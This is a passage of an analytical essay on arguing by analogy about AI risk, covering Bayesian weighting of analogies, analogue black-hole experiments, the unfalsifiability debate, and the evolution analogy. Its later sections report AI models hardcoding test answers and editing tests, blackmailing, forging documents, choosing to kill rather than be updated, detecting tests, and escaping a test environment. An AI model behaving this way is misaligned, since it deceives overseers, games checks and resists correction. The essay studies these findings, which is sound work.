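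The main answer to the difficulty is that an analogy can help set the starting probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that analogies are one of the most important ways to show that a new idea is serious, meaning that its starting probability is high enough for observations to make it believable. Suppose researchers observe something that is 1,000 times likelier if an idea is true than if it is false. If they gave the idea a 1% chance beforehand, they should now give it about 91%. If they gave it one chance in a billion, they should now give it only about one in a million, and they will probably go on ignoring it.

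An analogy can count only once towards the probability someone gives a claim. A reader who starts at 5% because of the chimpanzee analogy can't justify going up to 10% by recalling the same analogy.

### Sound that can't escape

Some philosophers of physics think an analogy can do more than this if someone runs an experiment on the source, because the result is new evidence. Their example is Stephen Hawking's prediction in the 1970s that black holes give off faint heat radiation. Physicists can't check this directly because the radiation would be far too weak to detect against the microwaves that fill the universe.

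In 1981 William Unruh suggested studying a substitute for black holes. If water drains from a bath faster than sound travels through it, sound from a loudspeaker below the plughole can't get back up into the bath, much as light can't get out of a black hole. Physicists call this a dumb hole, in the sense of "mute". Small sound waves in a suitable flow obey equations of the same form as those for light near a black hole, so Hawking's calculation carries over and implies that a dumb hole gives off faint sound.

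Hawking's calculation has a known weakness. If physicists trace the radiation back to the edge of the black hole, its wavelengths become so short that nobody knows what physics applies to them. The calculation for fluids has a similar weakness, because it involves sound waves shorter than the distance between atoms, where the fluid can't be treated as continuous. If a dumb hole gives off sound anyway, the weakness doesn't invalidate the prediction for the fluid, and perhaps it doesn't for the black hole either.

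In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas that can flow like a fluid. He described the result as experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction. The physicist Daniel Harlow said that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg took Steinhauer's side in 2017, but only under certain conditions. Put simply, these are:

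1. A mathematical model describes the laboratory system well enough.
2. A second model describes the black hole well enough.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
4. Nobody can observe the effect in the black hole.
5. Experimenters can produce the effect in the laboratory.

They also want a reason, from outside both models, to think that the differences between a fluid and a black hole don't affect the result. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold offered one in 2005, when they calculated that under certain assumptions the physics at the shortest wavelengths barely affects the radiation. Detecting the radiation in several different materials would give this idea some experimental support. In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), Thébault concludes that such experiments can provide the same type of evidence as conventional ones.

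Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) analysed this using probabilities in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*. If the fluid and the black hole are connected only by equations of the same form, the experiment does not change the probability that Hawking's model fits black holes. It raises that probability only if some uncertain assumption would make both models more likely to be right, in this case the assumption that short-wavelength physics barely matters.

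To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the assumption has a 60% chance of being true. Hawking's model has a 70% chance of fitting black holes if the assumption is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so its overall chance is 50%. Each kind of laboratory system has an 80% chance of showing the effect if the assumption is true and a 20% chance if it is false.

| Kinds of system that have shown the effect | Chance that the assumption is true | Chance that the model fits black holes |
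|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 63% |
| 2 | 96% | 68% |
| 3 | 99% | 69% |

More experiments can never raise the last figure above 70%, because Hawking's model could be wrong about black holes for some other reason even if the assumption is certainly true. Dardashti and colleagues call this saturation, and conclude that even a huge range of laboratory systems wouldn't settle the matter.

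They also prove that physicists learn less about black holes from a laboratory system they already understand well. Physicists could therefore learn more from an experiment on superfluid helium-3 than from one on a Bose–Einstein condensate, which is better understood. By the same reasoning, most analogies about AI add very little, because people already know how the events they draw on turned out, as with the end of the Cold War.

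### Never looking at a black hole

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object to the second condition. Nobody knows whether Hawking's model describes real black holes, which is why physicists wanted to test it. If it does, black holes emit the radiation, so anyone who assumes that the model fits has already assumed the conclusion.

They separate the claim that anything the model accurately describes gives off radiation from the claim that actual black holes do. In their view, experiments on fluids can support only the first.

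They make a similar objection to the calculation with probabilities. The calculation assumes that evidence about fluids is relevant to whether the model fits black holes, though not that the model does fit them. On that assumption, physicists could grow increasingly confident about black holes, up to some limit, without ever observing one.

Crowther and colleagues compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious, which might include the whole population of China taken as a single system. A dualist gives this idea only a 1% chance. It would be silly for the dualist to become more confident that China is conscious every time they meet another conscious human.

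The dualist is right, because the dualist and the functionalist both expected other humans to be conscious, and meeting a conscious human therefore favours neither view. Fluids are different. Someone who thought that short-wavelength physics would prevent the effect should have expected dumb holes to be silent, so detecting sound from one would be a reason to reconsider.

In *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) argue that the objection of assuming the conclusion would rule out too much. Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from its shadows by assuming that light travels in straight lines there, which nobody had confirmed. If that objection held, his observations would have been no evidence for mountains. Astronomers also use observations of some stars to predict the properties of more distant, inaccessible ones.

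But Nappo and Cangiotti don't accept the more enthusiastic claims either. Unruh and Schützhold's result helps only if their assumptions are true of black holes, and they themselves admitted that the exceptions don't seem physically impossible. Finding the effect in more fluids doesn't show that the assumptions are true of black holes.

They propose a middle position, that an experiment on a fluid can give limited support if it meets Hesse's three requirements for a good analogy. They read the first requirement loosely, asking only that people can recognise the similarities without first accepting the disputed model. They argue that dumb holes qualify, partly because physicists already accept that a black hole has a stable edge and that light travels as a wave with a maximum speed. They still think strong confirmation would need something like a direct observation of a black hole.

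This seems about right. Crowther and colleagues are correct that experiments on fluids can't show that fluids are relevant to black holes. The evidence for that has to come from somewhere else, but the experiments can provide some support even if the relevance isn't certain.

### A shared mechanism

The fluid is evidence about the black hole only to the extent that there is reason to think the same mechanism is at work in both. Equations of the same form may hint at a shared mechanism. Gravity and the electric force both fall to a quarter when the distance doubles, because both spread out through three-dimensional space and neither is carried by particles with mass. The weak nuclear force acts in the same space, but its carriers have mass, so it follows a different law. Someone who knew only that all three were forces might have expected them to behave alike.

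Medical researchers have a better reason to rely on mice than physicists have to rely on dumb holes. Mice and humans inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, so a drug often works through the same mechanism in both. Nappo and Cangiotti point out that dumb holes and black holes have no such common ancestry.

Chimpanzees and AI models have no shared origin, but today's models and future ones may have something closer to one, because companies develop each generation from the methods, and often the data, of the last. Studying a present model is therefore more like testing a drug on mice before giving it to people than like comparing AI with chimpanzees. The results could still mislead us about superintelligence if it differs in some critical way, such as having an ability to deceive its testers that no present model has.

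### Relevance as a number

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this connection. Suppose that, if an analogy is relevant, there is a 90% chance that a certain kind of AI will turn on its makers. There is a 20% chance that the analogy is relevant. If it isn't, other considerations suggest a 10% chance of the same outcome. The overall chance is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

So an analogy that suggests a 90% chance of disaster supports an estimate of only 26%. That is still well above 10%, and most people would want to know about a risk that large. But a reader who concludes from the story that disaster is nearly certain has not considered whether the story is relevant.

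Suppose researchers observe something in existing AI systems that is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds that the claim is true then fall from 26:74 to 26:740, which is a probability of about 3.4%.

| Chance that the analogy is relevant | Estimate from the analogy | Estimate after the direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 26% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 9.1% |
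| 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 100% | 90% | 47% |

The analogy has no effect on the claim's probability in the top row, but in the bottom row it is strong enough to keep that probability close to even after ten-to-one evidence against the claim. Two people may therefore agree about everything in the story and everything observed since, yet reach 3% and 47% because they disagree about how relevant the story is to AI.

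Direct evidence against the claim should also lower the probability that the analogy is relevant. A relevant analogy would make the claim very probable, so evidence against the claim is also evidence against relevance. An improbable conclusion can count against a set-up for the same reason. In this example, the probability of relevance falls from 20% to about 5%. A reader who returns to 20% in the next discussion ignores part of the evidence.

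The ten-to-one figure is as open to dispute as the 20%. Suppose the evidence is that existing models behave in a friendly way, which we would have a 90% chance of seeing if the claim were false and an 80% chance if it were true. The estimate then falls only from 26% to about 24%. Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with their critics is about this ratio, though they don't put it that way.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

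Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to refute. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they think predictions about superintelligence are credible only if they follow from a theory that has been tested on something. They call a theory functionally unfalsifiable if it makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems".

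Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally lead us to expect existing AIs to sometimes plot to kill everyone. Millions of people use these systems every day, in situations unlike any in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly talk because companies train AIs to produce it, and they add that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character. Barnett and colleagues reply with an analogy to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes the plot seriously without specific evidence.

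The cookie analogy is good for some purposes, but it draws on past experience that we don't have with AI. We trust the colleague because we have met many people who brought food to work, and almost none of them were poisoners. We also know what leads people who aren't poisoners to bake cookies. We have no record of superintelligences that were friendly when they were weaker.

There is also some tension in the charge. If the theory leads us to expect plots and there are none, then one of its predictions has failed, so it can't also be a theory that predicts nothing. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably answer that the fault lies with the theory's defenders, who explain away each failure. They do say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly.

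Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, and one commenter there defended arguments that don't begin from data. The commenter argued that if someone can describe a way an AI could deceive the people training it, that is a reason to worry about a future AI clever enough to use it, even if current models aren't. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible.

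This is a fair defence of reasoning before there are data. The physicists of 1942 could work out whether the atmosphere would burn without testing it. But they were using measured facts about nuclear reactions, and a structural argument about AI also needs premises that somebody has checked. Describing a deceptive strategy that an AI could use shows that deception is possible and worth investigating, but not how often training would produce an AI that used it.

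S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay point by point, argued that early systems may not show the behaviour. According to S.K., no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. The most advanced models can also probably detect when people are testing them. If so, it isn't surprising that nobody has caught one plotting, whatever it would do with more power.

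If weak systems would behave well whether or not the theory is true, as S.K. argues, their good behaviour is not evidence for or against it. The theory is left with whatever support it had before.

Yudkowsky and Soares list several kinds of misbehaviour in existing AI systems, including cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and say their theory predicts just this. Barnett and colleagues reply that such faults look human, not alien. It can be legitimate to count every bad act as evidence for the theory while giving little weight to the good ones. Suppose an AI passes some test of good behaviour 99% of the time if the theory is false and 95% of the time if it is true. A failure is then five times as likely if the theory is true, while a pass is only slight evidence against it.

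But a pass must still count slightly against the theory. With these figures, 56 independent passes would be ten-to-one evidence against it. A million friendly conversations with the same model aren't a million independent passes, since the same hidden flaw could be present in all of them. Even so, it is an arithmetic mistake to say that unfriendly behaviour is strong evidence for the theory but friendly behaviour is no evidence against it.

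Whether a theory is testable also depends on what it is competing with. Suppose one person expects AIs to stay friendly until they can take over and then to attack, while another expects them to stay friendly for good. Both predict the same behavior before the takeover, so no observation from that period can decide between them, and this is as much a problem for the optimist as for the pessimist. But a theory that would fit any observation, like a forecast that it may or may not rain tomorrow, is no more scientific because its rivals are vague too.

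A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but it is suspicious when someone is nearly certain of it. Barnett and colleagues have a strong case on this point, since the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses little doubt.

### What "straightforward" leaves out

Barnett's own forecast, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, has a similar problem. The commenter David Manheim called it reasoning by analogy with extra steps and pointed out that the advanced systems it describes don't exist yet. Barnett was therefore also describing them by comparison with something else.

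Manheim also thought that the word "straightforward" hid an assumption. It suggests a straight line, as if continuing at a steady pace were simpler or safer to assume than accelerating or jumping suddenly. Suppose an AI system could complete one-hour tasks last year and can complete two-hour tasks now. Adding an hour every year gives a forecast of seven-hour tasks in five years, while doubling every year gives 64-hour tasks. Both forecasts extend the trend, and both fit the two data points equally well.

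For Barnett's forecast, the more important trend is in how AIs behave. Inferring the behavior of much more capable models from that of present ones is still an analogy, so it needs a relevance figure too. That figure should be much higher than the one for chimpanzees, but calling the inference an extrapolation doesn't make it 100%.

Manheim thought that an open analogy at least lets everyone tell what the argument is. A listener who hears that AI is like a chimpanzee can question the comparison, which is harder to do when the speaker hasn't noticed making one. Manheim didn't think this made analogies safe, and wanted both sides to tie their arguments to concrete predictions.

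### A prediction about models that exist

Cotra said of her chimpanzee that it "doesn't necessarily matter how well you've tried to raise it". Anyone who applies this to AI can turn it into a prediction about present systems. Researchers could train pairs of models at several levels of capability, with the models in each pair differing only in that one gets much more careful training in good behaviour. They could then measure how often each model does something harmful when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. As models become more capable, the benefit of careful training should shrink if AI is like the chimpanzee, and last or grow if it is more like the retriever.

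This tests the analogy only if the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as harmful and how much shrinkage would matter, and each says how likely that result is. Otherwise, both can count any result as support for their own view. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, a pessimist could say that AIs do try to escape, while an optimist could say that the fault appeared early enough for people to fix it.

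Suppose they agree that the benefit has a 70% chance of shrinking if the pessimist's claim is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. A reader who gives the claim a 26% chance should raise that to 45% if the benefit shrinks and lower it to 13% if it doesn't. Either result would change her estimate more than hearing the chimpanzee analogy again, though neither would settle what a superintelligence will do.

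The prediction also has to come from the part of the analogy that supports the conclusion. Chimpanzees and language models can both learn to use tools, but confirming this would not show whether good training lasts. And if S.K. is right that models often detect when they are being tested, the researchers would need a way to check that theirs hadn't. A model that behaves well only under observation would make careful training look better than it is, and the optimist would win the bet even if the training hadn't lasted.

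## The evolution analogy taken through every step

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and some of those descendants invented contraception. Many people who worry about AI see a warning in this. Companies train AI systems to pursue our goals, but the systems may end up pursuing different ones, as we did. The argument is old for the field; in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution had made brains that would invent condoms.

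*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the argument as a conversation between two aliens who watch our ancestors and guess what they will want later. As *IABIED Book Review* retells it, one alien expects humans to care only about reproducing, and therefore to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to have children. The other expects them to care about things that used to go along with reproducing, such as tasty food, and to keep caring about them even after learning what evolution selected them for. The second alien is right, since people now sweeten their coffee with sucralose, which has no calories.

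### One set of premises and two conclusions

Biologists call evolution's standard *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. AI companies train models by *gradient descent*. A program works out, for each of the model's parameters, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the model's answers, and then nudges all of them in the better direction. It does this over and over. The argument then goes roughly like this:

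1. Natural selection shaped humans by how well they spread their genes.
2. It did so by giving them drives, such as a taste for sugar, that served this purpose at the time.
3. In modern surroundings, people often satisfy these drives in ways that don't spread their genes.
4. Gradient descent shapes an AI by how well it scores, much as natural selection shaped humans by how well they reproduced.
5. So an AI may acquire drives that serve its training score at first and lead away from it later.

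This is the weak conclusion, that an AI's drives can differ from what it was trained for. The strong conclusion is that they will almost certainly differ, and by enough for a powerful AI to kill us. The book draws the strong conclusion, calling a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". In an exchange in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that the book argues for more than a 10% chance of ruin, and that he wasn't arguing against a 10% chance.

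The strong conclusion needs further premises. The book accepts that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, only fools would build a deadly AI. So the conclusion also requires that developers miss some gap or fail to fix it, and that the gap is fatal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a gap opens, a 60% chance that developers don't find and fix it, and a 60% chance that it then kills everyone. The chance of ruin by this route is about 32%. To reach 95%, each figure would have to be about 98%.

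### Whether humans really went astray

*Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, since there are about eight billion people, far more than there are of any other ape. The essay adds that if intelligent species usually went astray, we would expect to find evidence of some that did, such as signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out or ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. But the lack of ruins mainly suggests that species capable of building cities are rare. Humans are the only one we know of, and we have had reliable contraception for only a few generations.

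*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects to how the book describes fitness. If evolution's standard were making as many copies of a molecule as possible, an animal could easily do well by filling its cells with spare DNA. Animals don't do this, because natural selection favours passing on traits, whatever molecule carries them. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, so on this view they are at least partly aligned with evolution's standard.

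Soares proposed a test of this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms for whatever would best spread your genes. A person who cared only about genetic fitness would accept, but almost everyone would refuse. This shows that people don't put fitness above everything else, though someone can refuse and still care a good deal about having grandchildren.

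One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* made the fair point that people have children at a rate far above chance but far below the maximum possible, and that whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation. That rate has been falling, from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two now.

Another objection is that reproduction was never the target of selection. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that, so far as the analogy holds, AIs should be likely to do what developers selected them to do. Zack M. Davis makes a similar point in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and Doomimir, who expects AI to kill everyone. Simplicia notes that we say farmers breed cows for milk, not for "fitness". By the same standard, nature selected people for finding mates, gathering food, making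 allies and avoiding disease, and people do want those things.

But this description is easier to give once we know how things turned out. "Selected for eating sweet things" and "selected for eating nourishing things" fitted our ancestors equally well, and only sucralose separates them. An AI developer has the same difficulty. A model that gives helpful answers in training may have learned to be helpful, or to look helpful to the people scoring it. Simplicia thinks that competent aliens would have predicted sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees, but says they would also predict that chatbots will care about three things for which humans have no words. (Davis prints them as untranslatable.)

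So the third premise survives in a modest form. The gap in humans is real but partial, and it took technology to open it.

### What the gap in humans depended on

Bartha's tests require a link within the source, and then a check that the target has everything the link depends on. Six things plausibly helped create the gap in humans.

| What the gap in humans depended on | In AI training |
|---|---|
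| Selection judged results and never motives | Present |
| It shaped a genome, which built a brain that then learned for itself | Absent |
| The genome could hold very little of what the brain would contain | Absent |
| Feedback was sparse | Absent in pretraining, partly present in reinforcement learning |
| Nobody could inspect the result or correct it | Partly absent |
| People later had options that their ancestors lacked | Present, though critics dispute the likeness |

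The second and third items weaken the analogy most. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares put the human genome at three billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so there is one bit of genome for about every 17,000 connections. A language model has no such bottleneck, because gradient descent adjusts the network itself. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up over a thousand times as much space as the genome.

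Barnett and colleagues compare this to the difference between training a network and training a procedure that trains a network. It would be no surprise if a network produced by such a procedure had odd quirks, but they would tell us little about networks that are trained directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that no genome could make every brain want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever its upbringing. If so, evolution's failure at an impossible task is very weak evidence that people will fail at a possible one. An AI developer in the same position would choose only a network's architecture and training settings and hope that it turned out well, which nobody is trying to do.

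Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes matters worse. In their account, natural selection had too few genes to encode a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors needed to look honest long before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe, and the simplest way to produce people who looked honest was to produce people who cared about honesty. Gradient descent can encode a vast number of conversational patterns, so this shortcut is less necessary, and the result could be an AI that looks like a good friend without being one.

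This is a different argument from the one the aliens were having. The original analogy is that AI training will fail as evolution did because the two processes are alike. The new argument is that AI training differs from evolution and so won't make real friends, even though evolution did. Both could be right, but anyone who uses both has to explain why the bottleneck matters so much to honesty when it matters so little to everything else.

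The new argument also depends on how strongly training favours simple solutions. Simplicia says neural networks generalise at all because training favours simple functions, and guesses that the simplest way to answer like a helpful assistant is to be one. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent favours simplicity, though much less strongly than natural selection does. Nobody in the exchange measures whether helpfulness or a good imitation of it is simpler for a network to learn.

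The amount of feedback differs almost as much. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection could accumulate only a handful of bits of information per generation. At five bits each, the 12,000 or so generations of our species would add up to 60,000 bits, which would fit on a few pages of plain text. Gradient descent computes a correction to billions of parameters from every batch of training text. Simplicia concludes that developers can supply as much supervision as they like, so weird drives are unlikely to develop.

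Doomimir answers that companies then put the model through reinforcement learning. Simplicia isn't worried, because these methods often penalise a model for straying far from what it would have said after pretraining. That answer is reasonable for a small amount of reinforcement learning on short replies. It's less reassuring when a model gets a single score at the end of a long coding task, which is closer to the feedback in evolution.

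Developers can also inspect what they have made. Simplicia's favourite example is a small network trained on modular arithmetic, the kind used for adding hours on a clock. Researchers confirmed that it had learned a method for doing the sums, but they knew what they were looking for, and nobody has a comparable account of why a large model is polite. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that skilled users often find ways to make a new model break its rules within hours of its release. Barnett and colleagues don't see why a superintelligence would face inputs chosen by its adversaries. This seems hasty, since any AI that deals with the public will meet people trying to trick it.

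### Whether modern life is a test or a new training run

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to the last item in the table. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope denies that humans show what happens when a trained system leaves the surroundings it trained in. The brain of someone born in a city today has been learning in the city since birth, rather than training on the savannah and then moving. So Pope counts ancient and modern people as two separate training runs that share a design, and it's no surprise that different data produced different people.

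Doomimir treats the modern world as the test that comes after training. Whether Doomimir or Pope is right depends on which part of a human corresponds to the AI. If it's the genome, which has changed little in ten thousand years, Doomimir is right that modern life tests an old design in new conditions. If it's the brain, Pope is right. The brain is the better counterpart because it is the part that has desires, and because gradient descent directly changes the part of the AI that corresponds to it. A model whose parameters stay fixed after release therefore has no close parallel in human evolution, though a model that kept learning from its users would have a closer one.

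Still, Pope's objection doesn't remove the worry about new options. An AI that could seize power would have a choice it never had in training, just as our ancestors never had the choice of sucralose. Developers can't easily simulate that situation, because an AI clever enough to take over might recognize the simulation.

We can check both sides for bias by asking what they would say if people had turned out to want nothing but descendants. Pope should still say that this was no evidence about AI, since evolution would have worked through a genome either way. An optimist who takes the eight billion people alive today as a sign that AI will turn out well is in a weaker position, because that argument relies on the analogy that Pope rejects.

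### The same history as an argument about speed

People also use human evolution to argue that AI will improve suddenly, a claim that divided readers of the mithril story. Human abilities grew enormously within a few thousand years, a very short time for evolution. Some researchers expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, when its abilities suddenly increase and the methods for controlling it stop working.

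Pope attributes the human leap to culture. If a brain updates itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, during which evolution makes one. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies, but humans began to pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

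On this account, the leap happened because almost all the learning that took place under evolution had been lost. AI developers put most of their computing power straight into training the network, so an AI can't make a billionfold gain by recovering lost learning.

Pope makes the point with an imaginary carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company fit landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from its record. The example isn't evidence about evolution, but it illustrates a good rule. Once we know what caused the outcome in an analogy's source, and know that the cause is missing from the target, we should stop citing the source, even as an illustration.

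Pope accepts that AI progress could still speed up sharply once AIs do much of the research on AI. He expects a smaller jump than the human one, with time for experiments along the way. He may be right, but his explanation of the human leap doesn't establish that. A sudden change could also happen for reasons unrelated to culture, because an AI as clever as its developers could reflect on its own goals or deceive the people testing it.

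### Raising a child or breeding a dog

Critics of the book usually suggest learning within a lifetime or animal breeding as a better source for the analogy than evolution.

| Source | Adjusts the brain itself | Someone chooses what to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No |
| Learning within a lifetime | Yes | Only in part |
| Animal breeding | No | Yes |
| AI training | Yes | Yes |

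Barnett and colleagues prefer the analogy with lifetime learning, because lifetime learning changes the connections that produce behaviour. They say that someone raised in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too, and conclude, "You do get what you train for." The example is an odd one, because the medieval Church condemned lending at interest, and some merchants in Christian Europe who had learned this rule also learned to get round it with contracts that earned interest under other names.

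Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Human Values Are Contingent*, that nobody can just raise an AI like a child, because upbringing works on a particular kind of brain. People wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe, probably because our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, and felt some of the pain they imagined. An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a brain like ours to use as a model. They compare someone who expects an AI to develop human kindness to someone who has seen only human arms and expects a robot's arm to be full of blood.

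It's uncertain whether AIs are so unlike us. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that pretraining uses a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives models human-like concepts of honesty and harm from an early stage. But a model can have these concepts without caring about them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that learns to predict what your friend Alice does when she's angry. The AI may be able to imitate her anger, but this learning doesn't make it angry.

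In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman rejects the comparison with learning for other reasons. Buckman notes that a network has separate phases for training and use, while people seem to learn all the time, and that pretraining takes an internet's worth of text. Both points are fair, but neither affects how precisely training can shape a network, which is the reason Barnett and colleagues give for their comparison.

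According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, breeding has a different advantage as an analogy, because breeders choose which traits to favour, as AI developers do. Parents can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, and human brains sometimes reward bullying and lying. After some ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of a stress hormone than wolves. Breeders selected for aggression in most of the breeds that attack people unprovoked. The essay expresses less confidence about a superintelligent dog, which might love its owners and still replace them with better ones.

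Breeders also get traits they didn't intend. Doomimir gives two examples. When researchers selected insects for living in small groups, the insects responded by eating one another's larvae. When farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in the coop, they got bullies that stopped their neighbours from laying. Simplicia says that these results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought about what the selection rewards. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir avoided the problem with hens by selecting whole cages for their joint output. That is encouraging, but pecking is easy to see, and a fault that nobody notices could survive any number of generations.

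None of the three sources matches AI training in both columns of the table, and all three support the weak conclusion. Upbringing and breeding both suggest that the trainer usually gets much of what they wanted, along with some surprises. This falls far short of showing that disaster is nearly certain, though an unexpected trait could do more harm in a superintelligence than in a farm animal.

### What trained models have done

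*The Evolution Argument Sucks* gives a good reason for not spending too long on any of these comparisons. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for guessing about the next one, but it would be absurd to estimate the casualties in Ukraine that way because there is direct evidence about that war. Similarly, an analogy with evolution may have been about the best guide to AI available in 2005, but now there are trained models to study.

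In 2022, researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to collect a coin, and they always put the coin at the end of the level. *IABIED Book Review* reports that when they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same score in training, so training couldn't distinguish between them. The sucralose example has the same structure, except that it involves a genome. A simple remedy would have been to put the coin in many different places during training, so that the AI lost points by running past it.

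Larger models do something similar when they cheat at programming. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Code that passes its tests normally works, just as sweet food normally contained calories. But in a February 2025 assessment quoted in the supplement, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected, or changed the tests. One user found that it apologised when caught and then did it again.

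Yudkowsky and Soares call such drives alien and Barnett and colleagues call them human, but the label matters less than either side suggests. The weak conclusion is true either way, because a human-like drive to cheat is still one the developers didn't want. The strong conclusion depends on how well people can find and remove such drives, which neither label settles.

Some failures may occur because training successfully taught the wrong thing. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions. According to the supplement, ChatGPT does this even though it can explain why it is harmful. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* attributes the behavior to the training objective, since companies also train models to be enjoyable to talk to. If so, the model learned what its makers rewarded. That is a serious problem, but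 it differs from the gap in the evolution analogy, where the standard stays the same and the drives depart from it.

The evolution analogy gave nobody a reason to expect *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the examples made clear that someone wanted the flawed code for a computer security class, so the model seems to have picked up what the flawed code implied about its author's character.

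This finding offers some hope, because if bad behaviour in one area spreads to others, good behaviour may too. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one". They doubt that what the model represents as goodness is real goodness, or that the model robustly pursues it. They note that a light adjustment can turn a model that professes virtue into one that professes vice. Barnett and colleagues say that fine control makes behaviour more predictable, but few people would have predicted the effects of such control over 6,000 pieces of code.

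Developers also test for worse behaviour before they release a model. In 2025, an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic believed the final version behaved roughly like other released models. Its extreme actions, such as attempted blackmail, were rare and hard to provoke, but more common than in earlier models. In a made-up scenario from another Anthropic test, nine out of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person rather than accept an update.

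An optimist can say that the worst behaviour came from an unfinished model, that developers found it in time, and that a model in a contrived story may just be playing its part. There is some evidence against the last point. In a scenario where Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive, Anthropic asked it to first consider whether it was in a test. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs when it said the situation was real, but in only 7% when it said it was a test. A model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour, but we wouldn't expect this result if it misbehaved only because it recognised the scenario as contrived.

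Unintended drives need not be malicious. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* describes an Anthropic study in which models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when the instructions said a bad grade would get the author punished, but only 3% of the time when a good grade would. A hopeful reader would see compassion in this, while an employer who wanted accurate grades would see graders who put their own preferences first. A more powerful AI could do the same with a more important decision.

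We also can't infer an AI's motives from its average behaviour. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. The CoinRun player, for example, collected nearly every coin in training without ever learning to look for one.

### A verdict on each conclusion

The weak conclusion is true. Writing out the premises almost settles it, because a "may" claim needs little support, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that evolution shows such a gap is possible. The direct evidence then makes the evolution analogy unnecessary. One reader of that essay stated the underlying argument without mentioning biology. If you adjust a huge number of parameters until a system scores well, you still don't know how it gets the score, so you can't be confident about what it will do in new situations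 until you study it further.

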